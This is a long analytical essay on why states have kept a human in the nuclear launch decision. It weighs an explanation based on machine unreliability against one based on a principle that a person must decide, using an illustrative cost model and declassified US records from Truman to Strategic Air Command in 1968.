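# Why Humans Kept Control of Nuclear Launch: Unreliable Warning or a Principle About Who Decides

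## Human control of nuclear launch and two explanations for it

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The largest nuclear forces depend on satellites, radars and computers to watch for an attack and to carry orders, and much of that work has run automatically for decades. Ordering a launch is different. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, compared the procedures of all nine states and found automated processes along the chain of command but "nothing automatic in the execution of a launch order". (Outsiders know very little about North Korea, and Lewis and Tertrais allow that it may have planned an automatic response to the destruction of its capital.)

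There are two main explanations for why people have kept control of nuclear launch. The reliability explanation is that warning systems and computers made too many errors for anyone to trust them with a launch. The principle explanation is that states believed a person must decide, however good the machines were. Telling the two apart requires knowing what a launch involves and which parts of it people still do.

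### The four steps of a launch

A launch in response to an attack has four steps. Detection means noticing that missiles have taken off. Assessment means working out from the warning data whether the attack is real, how large it is, where it came from and where it is heading. Decision means choosing whether to respond and how. Execution means carrying out the launch.

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes how the steps in a launch decision would fit together during a Russian missile attack on the United States. Blair had been a launch officer for Minuteman, the American land-based missile, and later became a leading critic of rapid launch.

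| Minutes after Russian launch | Sensors and computers | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missiles' hot exhaust and send the data to warning centres | |
| 4 | | Warning teams report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
| 4 to 9 | | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers to a conference |
| 9 to 10 | | The head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options |
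| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; computers update the predicted targets | Warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 17.5 | | The president chooses an option and proves their identity with a code |
| 18 to 20 | | The Pentagon war room formats and transmits the order |
| 20 to 22 | | Crews authenticate the order, unlock the missiles and send launch signals |
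| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos | |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode | |

Detection is almost entirely automatic, but it is incomplete. Blair expects that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected.

Machines and people share the assessment. The American system combines data from ground and space sensors and looks for what officials call dual phenomenology. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains this as evidence from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared. The idea is that a fault in one kind of sensor is unlikely to show up in the other. Computers calculate where the warheads will land, but people still make the judgment. On Blair's timeline, they have to make a first one at minute four, when satellite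 data is available but radar data is not.

The president decides whether to launch nuclear weapons, and no software makes that decision. But the president can have the formal power to refuse and almost no independent grounds for refusing. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who wrote that the warning system reduces the decision-maker's role "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors and the communication systems".

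Executing a launch is partly automated and partly manual. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes rockets that can transmit launch codes to missile silos from the air, and cites reports that the United States and Russia could each retarget all their missiles in about ten seconds. But according to Lewis and Tertrais, four officers in two separate launch capsules must turn their keys at the same time to fire an American land-based missile.

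### Warning times and two kinds of error

The pressure to automate comes mostly from how little time there is to decide. The US Congressional Research Service estimates that a missile launched from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine closer to the American coast perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that the other steps in the process leave the president less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. Sankaran gives a wider range of flight times, from eight to 35 minutes, depending on the trajectory.

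These limits matter only if a state wants to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after sensors report an attack but before the first warhead lands. Launch under attack often means the same thing, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically during the Cold War. The National Security Archive (2019), a non-governmental group that publishes declassified records, notes that Strategic Air Command, the US bomber and missile force of the time, used launch under attack more narrowly. There, it meant that commanders would wait for confirmation of the attack before launching, but not for massive destruction.

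The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. Missile submarines at sea and bombers that have left their bases make this possible, and the Congressional Research Service points out that they let a president delay the response. Not every nuclear decision starts with a surprise attack, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) observes that leaders may have days or weeks in a crisis that builds slowly.

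A warning system can fail by reporting an attack that isn't happening (a false alarm) or by not reporting a real attack in time (a missed attack). With any given set of sensors, operators who treat fainter signals as an attack will miss fewer real attacks but raise more false alarms. Horowitz and colleagues report that American officials have worried more about false alarms, while Chinese officials have worried more about missed attacks because they feared a disarming strike that their early warning would not catch.

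The harm from each error depends on the launch policy. Under launch on warning, a false alarm that nobody catches starts a nuclear war, since nobody can call a missile back. A state that plans to ride out an attack can wait to see whether anything explodes. But if its forces are vulnerable, waiting may leave it unable to retaliate.

### Human control and political control

Launch authority is the recognised power to order the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States the president holds it alone and needs no agreement from Congress or the military. In the United Kingdom it belongs to the prime minister, and in Pakistan to a committee. This authority is separate from the physical ability to launch, since a president has no device for firing a missile and the crews who could fire one have no right to do so without an order. Lewis and Tertrais trace these arrangements to what the political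 scientist Peter Feaver calls the "always/never" dilemma: the weapons must always fire when the proper authority orders it, and never otherwise. Measures that help meet one of these requirements tend to make the other harder to meet.

Predelegation is one way of leaning towards "always". It gives military commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. In the American case described in *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), certain commanders could respond to a major attack if there was no time or no means to reach the president. Under devolution, by contrast, the leader's whole authority passes to a successor, as when a vice president takes over.

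A second set of terms describes the relation between a person and a machine. *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (Arms Control Association, 2026) takes its definition of a human "in the loop" from a 2012 US Defense Department policy, under which a human operator must select and authorise the targets. A human "on the loop" can stop an automated action, but the machine does not need their consent to proceed. With the human "out of the loop", the machine acts without any human involvement. Applied to nuclear launch, a human is in the loop if nothing fires until somebody authorises it, and on the loop if the missiles launch at the end of a countdown unless somebody intervenes. The difference is largest when people are dead, cut off or confused, because their failure to act prevents a launch only if they are in the loop.

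Discussions of "human control" often conflate the rule that a human, not a machine, must decide with the rule that a political leader, not a military officer, must decide. American sole authority is a rule of the second kind. Knight-Boyle traces its first written form to 1948, when the National Security Council assigned the decision to "the Chief Executive". The rule settled whether the president or the generals would decide, and machines were not in contention.

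A state can follow one of these rules without the other. Predelegation keeps a human in the decision but gives up some political control. On most accounts, so did Perimeter, the Soviet system for passing on a launch order if the leadership was destroyed, which handed authority to duty officers in a bunker. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime afraid of a coup might instead tighten political control by taking humans out, automating its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them without relying on the wider officer corps. The British government's 2022 promise to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons covered both rules.

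A president who refuses to let generals launch on their own has defended political control. That is consistent with believing that no machine should decide, but it doesn't prove the president believes it. Still, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) treats handing authority to a machine as closely related to handing it to a subordinate, except that the subordinate still has to choose to fire.

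### The reliability explanation

The reliability explanation is much stronger when it rests on the novelty of a surprise nuclear attack rather than on the flaws of early radars and computers. Most of this stronger argument is in Horowitz and colleagues' paper. Rule-based software does well in settings its designers foresaw and often badly in new ones, and a surprise nuclear attack is about as new as a setting could be. Nobody has data from one, so the analysts who write the rules may not know which signs to look for. Machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples, has no examples of such an attack to learn from and could at best report that something unusual is happening.

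A person can consider things that nobody thought to program. The Soviet officer who dismissed a false alarm in 1983 reasoned, among other things, that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. Fred Iklé, a former US official, said that anyone who promised a "totally reliable and safe" launch-on-warning posture was a fool. If Iklé was right, even a very low error rate would be too high, because a single error could start a nuclear war.

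Some of this is out of date, because Horowitz and colleagues were judging the machine learning of 2019 when they called it too immature for high-risk tasks such as nuclear operations, and AI has improved enormously since then. But data on real attacks is still scarce, which also makes it hard to show that a system has improved.

On this explanation, the person is there to catch errors and is worth keeping only if they catch more than they add. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can weaken this case for human control by leading people to approve whatever the machine reports. Horowitz and colleagues give the example of American Patriot air-defence crews in 2003, who had the final say over firing but trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar systems and shot down two friendly aircraft.

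### The principle explanation

The principle explanation treats nuclear retaliation as a choice that facts alone cannot settle. A machine might judge better than a person whether missiles are on their way, but even a perfect assessment would leave open whether to kill millions of people in return. The president could retaliate at once, wait, or pick a smaller or non-nuclear response. Cox and Williams, whom Schwartz and Horowitz quote, favour wider use of AI in nuclear deterrence but insist that "accountable humans make the moral and ethical calculus" before any nuclear use. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, expects AI to match or exceed human performance in more and more national security work and calls humans "highly fallible", yet concludes that launch must remain "a distinctly human responsibility".

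Only one of the two arguments here is fully independent of how good machines are. Shanahan also says that machines cannot replicate moral judgement, common sense or an understanding of context. Someone who held the principle only for this reason would have to give it up if machines acquired those abilities. The argument from accountability is stronger, because somebody must answer for the use of nuclear weapons and a machine cannot do that, however accurate it becomes.

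Evidence that officials believed a person should decide on nuclear launch is not enough to show that this principle explains what states did. The belief must also have influenced governments enough that they would have kept a person in the decision even if a trustworthy machine had been available and refusing it had left them worse off.

### Why the difference matters

While sensors are poor, both explanations predict that a person decides. Their implications differ once sensors and computers become good. Schwartz and Horowitz describe an optimistic case in which AI reduces both false alarms and missed attacks by processing more data than people can handle in a few minutes. If that happens, the main reason for keeping a person in the decision gradually weakens under the reliability explanation but remains as strong as before under the principle explanation.

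The answer affects how much weight to give current promises, such as the American and Chinese presidents' joint statement in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expresses doubt that states would keep to such a red line, partly because automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. It also acknowledges that delegating to AI could lead to more rational decisions. If a government had kept humans in the loop only because machines were unreliable, that possibility would be a strong reason to change its mind.

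Both explanations can be partly true. Doubts about the machines might explain why people help assess warnings, while a principle might explain why a person decides whether to launch. States might also differ, with one holding the principle and another only distrusting its computers. A rule that began as a precaution against faulty radars could also become a principle after officials had repeated it for decades.

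Some states may have had no use for automation. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a state confident that its forces would survive a first strike gains little from automating its response, because a missed attack would not disarm it. A state that fears losing its forces or its leaders has more to gain and may accept more risk. A country with submarines safely at sea gives up very little by keeping people in charge of launch, so its restraint is weak evidence for either explanation. The more informative cases are states that feared being disarmed and could have gained some security by handing the decision to a machine.

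## What each explanation predicts as warning improves

A small model can show how good machines would have to be before a government worried only about errors took people out of the launch decision, and where a government acting on a principle would behave differently. The numbers are illustrative and chosen for easy arithmetic. They are not estimates of the real risks, though officials sometimes made such estimates.

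### How much an alarm proves

How likely an alarm is to be real depends on how often attacks happen as well as on how good the sensor is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two. Suppose an attack comes once in 1,000 years on average, and a sensor detects every attack but also gives one false alarm a year. Over 1,000 years the sensor will raise about 1,001 alarms, of which one is real, so about 0.1% of alarms are real. For a sensor that detects every attack, the share of alarms that are real is *q* / (*q* + *r*), where *q* is the yearly rate of attacks and *r* is the yearly rate of false alarms.

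Adding a second sensor makes alarms much more reliable if the two sensors are independent. Suppose each gives one false alarm a year, lasting ten minutes, and the system reports an attack only when both are in alarm at once. Two false alarms overlap only if one sensor's alarm starts within ten minutes before or after the other's, a window of 20 minutes in a year of 525,600 minutes. A false double alarm therefore happens about once in 26,000 years. Real attacks still come once in 1,000 years, so about 96% of double alarms are real.

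Almost all of this improvement disappears if the sensors share even a few faults. If 1% of false alarms come from a cause that affects both sensors, a false double alarm happens about once in 100 years, ten times as often as an attack, and the share of double alarms that are real falls to about 9%. Eliminating every other fault in both sensors would leave that share at about 9%.

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, gives a real example of a shared cause. In November 1979 somebody mistakenly loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer. A realistic training tape supplies the data that all the sensors would produce in a real attack, so Lin argues that an AI combining the sensor data would almost certainly have concluded that an attack was under way. Recognising the mistake required looking outside the sensor data. A machine could do that too,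 but only if its designers had given it access to the right information before they knew what would go wrong.

Requiring two sensors to agree also means missing more attacks. If each sensor independently detects 90% of attacks, both will detect only 81%. This would matter most to a state more worried about missed attacks than false alarms, as Chinese officials reportedly have been.

The attack rate, *q*, is the hardest number to estimate. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, which discusses the American command and warning system, treats probability as a degree of belief, and beliefs change in a crisis. Suppose officials come to think that attacks come once every ten years rather than once every 1,000. They would now judge the double alarm that was 9% likely to be real, because of shared faults, to be 91% likely, even though the sensors have not improved. If the officials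 have misread the crisis, they will be confident in a wrong estimate.

### When a state would automate

The model compares two arrangements for launch on warning. In one, a person decides after each alarm. In the other, a machine fires whenever the alarm sounds.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Attacks per year | 0.001 |
| *m* | Chance that people respond too late to a real attack | 0.2 |
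| *B* | Benefit of responding in time | 1 unit |
| *r* | False alarms per year that the machine would act on | Varies |
| *h* | Share of those false alarms that a person would stop | 0.9 |
| *C* | Cost of a mistaken launch | 10 units |

The machine's advantage is that it is never late. It gains *B* in every attack to which people would have responded too late, which is worth *qmB* a year on average. Its disadvantage is that it launches on false alarms that a person would have stopped, at an average cost of *rhC* a year. On the reliability explanation, a state automates when

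*qmB* > *rhC*

With the values in the table, *r* has to fall below about one in 45,000 years. The condition is equivalent to *q*/*r* > (*h*/*m*) × (*C*/*B*). The left side is the odds that an alarm is real, and the right side is 45, so the state automates only if a real alarm is more than 45 times as likely as a false one.

With two fully independent sensors, the odds that an alarm is real are about 26 to one, which isn't enough to justify automatic launch. A state that cared only about avoiding errors would therefore keep a person in the decision even when 96% of its alarms were real.

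States can also choose to ride out an attack, which rules out mistaken launches but means they never respond in time. Letting a person launch on warning is better than riding it out when *q*(1 − *m*)*B* > *r*(1 − *h*)*C*. With these values, that requires *r* to be below one in 1,250 years.

| Warning system | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Best choice if only errors matter |
|---|---|---|---|
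| One sensor | 1 a year | 0.1% | Ride out the attack |
| Two sensors with 1% shared faults | About 1 in 100 years | 9% | Ride out the attack |
| Two fully independent sensors | 1 in 26,000 years | 96% | A person decides on warning |
| Anything better than the threshold | Less than 1 in 45,000 years | At least 98% | A machine fires on warning |

The reliability explanation therefore predicts that a person will have the power to launch on warning only when warning is good enough to act on but not good enough to act on automatically. In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Marsh also found that accidental war was not very probable under a policy of launch under attack but significantly more likely under launch on warning.

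According to a War on the Rocks commentary that compares the risks of surprise attack and inappropriate launch under American nuclear policy, the risk of surprise attack is probably not significant. A low *q* makes automation harder to justify at any given error rate. But if *q* rises to one in ten years during a crisis, the threshold for automation loosens from one false alarm in 45,000 years to one in 450.

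The share of errors that people catch, *h*, is unlikely to stay at 0.9 as machines improve. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues point out in *Prove It Before You Use It* (2023) that an operator reading radar data judges whether a missile is there, whereas an operator using an algorithm may see only its conclusion. Because attacks are so rare, the algorithm will correctly report "no attack" many times, and people will come to overestimate its accuracy. If this automation bias lowered *h* from 0.9 to 0.1, the threshold for automation would loosen to one false alarm in 5,000 years, and two independent sensors would meet it.

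No government could confirm by observation that its system met the threshold. After a period with no errors, one can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about three divided by the length of the period. Confirming a rate of one in 45,000 years would therefore take about 135,000 years of faultless operation. Simulations could supply more experience, but Hruby and Miller note that there is little real data on early-warning failures to build them from (*Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Lindsay recalls a similar objection from David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on the Reagan administration's missile defence programme (*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, 2023). Parnas argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before its first real use, partly because its designers could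 not know what the enemy's missiles and decoys would look like.

This kind of doubt counts heavily against automation. Suppose a government is 99% sure that its machine makes one error in a million years, but thinks there is a 1% chance that a hidden flaw causes one error every 100 years. The machine's expected error rate is then about one in 10,000 years, more than four times the threshold, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. That doubt could remain even if an AI performed superbly in every test.

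The model leaves out some things that would matter to a real government. One is any benefit from making nuclear threats more believable, which Schwartz and Horowitz consider a possible attraction of automation. Another is that a leader might misread a crisis and launch with no alarm at all, since the model includes the person only as a check on alarms.

### Extreme costs and survivable forces

A state that cared only about reliability could still look as if it were acting on a principle. If a mistaken launch is 1,000 times as bad as a timely response is good, rather than ten times, the error rate has to fall below one in 4.5 million years. No one could plausibly show that a machine met that standard, so officials would refuse every proposal to automate and might reasonably say that they would never accept one.

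How a government treats human error helps show whether error is its real reason for refusing to let a machine launch. In the model, people still let through one false alarm in ten. If a mistaken launch is judged this harmful, the state should not allow even a person to launch on warning unless false alarms come less than once in 125,000 years. Two independent sensors produce them far more often than that, so a government this afraid of mistakes should give up launch on warning altogether. If it lets a president launch within minutes of an alarm but refuses to consider a machine, it must either think people almost never get this wrong or have some reason besides errors. Some analysts have proposed a numerical limit on the risk of accidental launch, which makes sense only for someone willing to weigh that risk against other things.

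When a state is sure that its forces would survive a first strike, *m* is instead close to zero. Then *qmB* is also close to zero, and even a machine with perfect sensors would add almost nothing.

The value of *m* depends on what a state builds and how it plans to fight. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of American missiles in silos would probably survive a first strike. They also support retired admiral James Winnefeld's proposed policy, "decide under attack". The president could respond to a warning by ordering a delayed strike, then cancel it if the warning proved false. If the president died or lost contact in the meantime, the strike could still go ahead.

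This lowers *m* without giving the first decision to a machine, but it weakens human control afterward. Once the president gives the order, a launch can go ahead without anyone confirming that the attack is real, and only a person who is alive and able to communicate can stop it. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy could fake an attack convincingly across several systems and then cut communications, but they argue that the delay and the alternative channels would make a mistaken launch less likely.

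### A principle as a bar or as a cost

The simplest model of the principle explanation is an absolute ban on automatic launch. The state doesn't have that option, so no change in *q*, *m*, *r* or *C* can lead the state to choose it. Even if warning became perfect and people were certain to respond too late, the state would accept being unable to retaliate.

Few government commitments are that firm. A weaker version gives automation a fixed yearly cost, *K*, which stands for the wrong of letting a machine hold this power. The state now automates when

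*qmB* > *rhC* + *K*

As the machine improves, *rhC* shrinks to zero and *K* stays the same. At the illustrative values, a perfect machine is worth 0.0002*B* a year. If *K* is 0.001*B*, five times as much, the state keeps a person in the decision. If the attack rate then rises from one in 1,000 years to one in 100, the machine is worth 0.002*B* a year, which exceeds *K*, and the state lets the machine decide. A state might therefore keep its principle through decades of better technology but abandon it when a severe crisis makes an attack more likely.

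If *K* is below 0.0002*B*, officials may sincerely believe that a person should decide, but the belief stops affecting their choice once the sensors are perfect. In that case, they held the principle, but it doesn't explain why people kept control.

It also matters what people object to. Some might object to a machine having the authority at all, which counts against the system in every year it is switched on. Others might object only to a machine actually choosing to kill, which counts against the system only if it fires. With a perfect machine, this second objection grows in proportion to the number of attacks, as does the benefit. A higher risk of attack would then not weaken the principle, although a higher chance of people responding too late still would.

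### Whether better prediction makes judgement more valuable

Better sensors lower *r*, but they cannot determine *B* or *C*. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2021) uses a similar distinction to argue that AI will make people more important in war.

Their earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), divides decisions into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from what is available, and judgement means working out what the possible outcomes are worth. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* gives the example of a machine that may predict rain, while a person has to decide whether avoiding it is worth carrying an umbrella. In a nuclear launch, assessment is mostly prediction, and deciding whether to retaliate requires judgement.

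The economic part of the argument is that when something gets cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable. When bread gets cheaper, people want more butter. AI makes prediction cheaper, so people will make more predictions and have more need for someone to decide what to do about them.

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) gives a formal version. Standard decision theory assigns a known payoff, *u*(*x*, *θ*), to each action *x* in each state *θ*, and a prediction only changes how likely each state is. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, the payoffs are unknown until a person spends time and effort working them out. For example, a bank that is unsure whether a card payment is fraudulent has to work out how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief.

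They find that prediction and judgement make each other more valuable as long as judgement isn't too difficult. That condition may not hold for nuclear launch, because a president with a few minutes to weigh millions of deaths may be unable to work out the payoffs at all. A better prediction of where the warheads will land doesn't help with that.

Goldfarb and Lindsay are more confident that people have an advantage here. They expect machines to do best when data is plentiful and goals are well defined, as in logistics, and people when data is sparse and judgement is difficult, as in strategy and command. Nuclear launch seems to belong with strategy and command. But they accept that if someone can specify a judgement precisely in advance, a machine can carry it out.

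Presidents already choose among nuclear options that planners prepared long before. A leader could also write a rule in advance, such as "if hundreds of warheads are about to land on our missile fields, retaliate against theirs". Lindsay later wrote that full automation may be feasible for "if X then Y" decisions when there is also plenty of data for telling X from not-X. Once the rule is written, only the data is missing, so the remaining objection is doubt about whether the machine can recognise the attack, which is the reliability explanation.

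The argument is stronger for more ambiguous attacks, such as a few missiles of uncertain origin or a launch that may have been accidental. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever enemy to change the problem until the old rules no longer fit. A state could still automate its response to a massive attack and leave everything else to people.

Another objection is that machines may learn to judge. Agrawal and colleagues assumed that AI had no way, beyond rudimentary experiments, to infer what a person values. That is much less true now that developers train AI systems on people's ratings of the systems' answers, and the systems learn to predict those preferences in new cases. Lin wants wisdom, compassion and mercy in nuclear decisions, and thinks people who feel no horror at nuclear war are probably the wrong people to make them. But he is unsure whether only humans will be able to show these qualities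 in the long term.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) concedes this less readily. It argues that intuition and practical judgement allow insights that AI systems cannot have, and that people can apply this judgement to the opaque systems themselves. In the model, this is a claim about *h* that evidence could overturn, namely that an experienced officer can sense when to distrust the machine.

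Even if all of these objections fail, the argument shows only that a person has to supply the values. The principle explanation also requires a person to apply them at the time of the attack. A leader who approved a retaliation rule a year earlier has supplied the values as fully as one who decides during the attack.

### Whether somebody must answer for a launch

The argument from accountability is more likely to hold even if machines become perfect, because they still could not stand trial, lose an election or feel ashamed. Goldfarb and Lindsay worry that relying on AI could spread responsibility so widely that "everyone is responsible, and no one is".

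A critic of the principle can reply that whoever switched the machine on is accountable for what it does, just as leaders answer for standing orders such as predelegation. A defender can answer that approving a policy is different from choosing a particular act. A leader who approved automatic retaliation years earlier wouldn't have known who would attack, whether the attack would be deliberate, or what the enemy would say in the last few minutes. Nobody would have decided that this particular attack called for that response. The difference seems real, but it shrinks as the rule gets more detailed.

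There may also be nobody left to hold a leader to account after a nuclear war, so accountability would have to work beforehand, by making people careful. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed the 1983 alarm, later told an interviewer quoted by Sankaran that he hadn't wanted to be "the one responsible for starting a third world war". Fear of responsibility seems to have made him a better check on the machine. But if that is why accountability matters, it is another way of raising *h*, and a machine that made fewer mistakes without fear would do just as well. The same fear could make an officer hesitate in a real attack, which would raise *m*.

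Accountability also means little if the leader has no independent grounds for refusing. Lin imagines an extreme command chain in which AI handles everything from the sensor data to a high-confidence recommendation. The leader would take the blame for a decision the AI had effectively made. To take accountability seriously, a state would have to give its leader time to think and sources of information that don't all pass through the same system. Both are expensive, so paying for them is better evidence of a principle than only promising to keep a human in the loop.

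### Predictions that can be tested

If sensors improve and launch procedures stay the same, this counts against the reliability explanation only if the sensors became good enough to cross the threshold for automating launch. Even an improvement from one false alarm a year to one in 1,000 years would leave the illustrative state far from that threshold. Smaller changes should come earlier, such as having fewer people check each alarm or giving them less time to do it.

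Predelegation to officers doesn't separate the explanations either, because an officer is a person. The explanations differ when a state expects its officers to be dead or cut off as well. If only errors matter, a machine becomes more attractive as *m* rises, whereas a state with an absolute bar on machine launch would accept that it might not retaliate.

Stated reasons help distinguish the two explanations when they include a condition. Hruby and Miller recommend banning fully autonomous nuclear-weapon systems "until the technology is better understood and proven", a reliability argument that would no longer apply once the technology met that standard. Shanahan sees launch as a distinctly human responsibility and sets no such condition. But officials choose reasons that will persuade their audience, and someone with a firm principle might cite false alarms because nobody disputes that they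 are bad. What governments gave up to keep people in control is better evidence because it is harder to fake.

| Evidence | Reliability explanation | Principle explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time | As time gets shorter, states become more willing to automate launch | States buy time with survivable forces or delayed responses, or accept that they may respond too late |
| Delegation | Authority goes to officers or machines, depending on which would do better | Authority may go to officers but not to machines, even if the officers may not survive |
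| Stated reasons | False alarms, untested software and bans that last until the technology improves | Responsibility, legitimacy and morality, with no condition about performance |
| Reaction to better sensors | Fewer human checks, then automatic launch once errors are rare enough | Better information for the person who decides, with no automatic launch unless the danger outweighs the principle |

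## Reasons officials gave in declassified records

From the late 1950s to the early 1980s, American officials wrote papers arguing about launch on warning, mostly about whether a president should fire missiles based on sensor data. The government has since declassified many of these papers. None of those discussed here contains a proposal to let a computer give the order, so the reasons people gave for disliking a fast launch are only indirect evidence about the two explanations.

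An objection supports the reliability explanation if better sensors would have answered it, and the principle explanation if it would have applied even to a machine that never made mistakes. Many objections support neither, because they concern which officials should decide, what the missiles should hit or how the Soviet Union would react.

### Truman's decisions on custody and authority

In 1948, President Truman kept the decision to use nuclear weapons for himself in a dispute over how far civilians should trust the armed forces. The United States had no missile-warning system at the time, so doubts about sensors cannot explain his choice.

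Truman had first reserved the decision in August 1945. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the Army chief of staff told the head of the bomb project not to release another bomb on Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, a history on the website President and the Bomb, attributes the policy to his fear that the military would use the bomb unwisely. Legal and constitutional arguments came later. According to a book excerpt on CrimeReads, when officials discussed military control of the bomb, Truman kept repeating that he had ordered its use once and never wanted to do so again.

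On 21 July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, defence leaders asked Truman to transfer custody of the atomic bombs from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to the armed forces. In a diary entry, the National Security Archive's *Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), Defense Secretary James Forrestal recorded their argument that whoever would have to deliver the bomb should hold it and be familiar with it, and that authority should be concentrated. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, replied that the bomb was not simply another weapon, because using it had such wide diplomatic consequences. Truman said that the responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he proposed to keep that responsibility.

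*A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) quotes Lilienthal's fuller record, in which Truman said that "this isn't a military weapon" because it is used "to wipe out women and children and unarmed people". Army Secretary Kenneth Royall complained that spending 98% of the atomic energy money on weapons made no sense if nobody was going to use them. In his notes, the National Security Archive's *Meeting with the President* (1948), Lilienthal remarked that if Truman was wondering whether he could trust the military with the bomb, this performance could not have reassured him. Three days later Truman announced that civilians would keep custody. The first reason in his public statement (Truman Library, 1948) was that "a free society places the civil authority above the military power".

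In a May 1948 memo quoted in President and the Bomb's *NSC-30, "United States Policy on Atomic Warfare"*, Royall also asked whether the Joint Chiefs of Staff could authorise nuclear use on their own initiative, or whether the decision belonged to the president or some other part of the government. He wanted the matter settled so that officials would know the answer if an attack came suddenly. That September, the National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare* assigned the decision to the president. The council reasoned that nobody could forecast the circumstances of a war and that choosing targets for this weapon required political as well as military responsibility.

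Most of these are reasons for keeping generals from deciding, and they don't show what Truman would have thought of a machine. The exception is the point about unforeseeable wars. The council's warning that "a prescription preceding diagnosis could invite disaster" would count against any launch rule written in advance, whether officers or computers carried it out. But the council also had a tactical motive for leaving the question open, because it did not want the Soviet Union to see the slightest hint that Washington might hold back.

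Truman kept nearly all nuclear weapons in civilian custody and let the armed forces have only nine complete weapons, starting in 1951. Under President Eisenhower, new weapon designs and a growing demand for readiness, which civilian custody hindered, led the government to hand over the rest in stages. By January 1961 the military held about 90% of more than 18,000 weapons. The president still held the authority to order their use, although Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission for emergencies.

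### Missiles that nobody could recall

Once missiles could cross the ocean in half an hour, some civilian officials took a fast launch for granted. Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser, told Eisenhower in June 1959 that infrared sensors could give enough time to fire American missiles before Soviet ones destroyed them. But in June 1960 Gerard Smith, who ran policy planning at the State Department, questioned the need for "instant reaction" in a proposed NATO missile force. He reasoned that the force would not need to hurry if its missiles could survive an attack, as its commander had said they should.

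The National Security Council's Planning Board, on which Smith sat, took up the issue in July 1960, in a paper that Burr (2001) describes in *Launch on Warning*. A new radar chain, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, would give at most 15 minutes' notice. The board doubted that this system or its successors could provide early warning with high confidence, and said it was "essential" to avoid firing missiles on a false warning. It preferred a "reliable bomb alarm system", a network of detectors that would report actual nuclear explosions on American soil.

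This argument about reliability depends on the consequences of an error as much as on how often errors happen. The board accepted that bombers could take off on warning because they could be called back. Under a procedure that Eisenhower had approved in 1958, bombers would fly to set points outside Soviet territory and wait for an order to attack or return. Missiles could not be called back after launch. Officials made the same distinction two decades later. In 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter, in a memo quoted by Time, that automated warning might sometimes mislead but that there was no chance of "irretrievable actions" based on "ambiguous computer information". President Reagan's 1981 directive on nuclear weapons likewise required the United States to be ready to launch its "recallable bomber forces" on warning.

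The most sweeping refusal on record is attributed to Robert McNamara, the defense secretary from 1961. General Bernard Schriever had argued for a new infrared warning satellite, saying it would make launch on warning possible. A witness later recalled that McNamara was "furious" and said the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles. If so, he was willing to pay for survivable forces to avoid a hurried decision, as the principle explanation predicts. But the recollection includes no reason, and fear of a false alarm would explain the remark just as well.

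McNamara rejected an early-warning satellite in August 1962, partly because hardened silos made early warning less important. He later held the Minuteman force at 1,000 when the Air Force wanted 1,200. In November 1961, he had told a senator that 15 minutes was enough to assess a warning, confer with the president, send the order, and launch the alert bombers and some of the missiles. Burr thinks McNamara may have been ambivalent.

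### Militarily best but politically unacceptable

By 1968, planners at Strategic Air Command had a new reason to want a fast launch. Soviet submarines might explode warheads above the Minuteman fields and prevent the missiles from launching until heavier warheads arrived. Strategic Air Command (1969), the official history for the first half of 1968, records the planners' view that firing on warning was "the best military answer" but "politically unacceptable".

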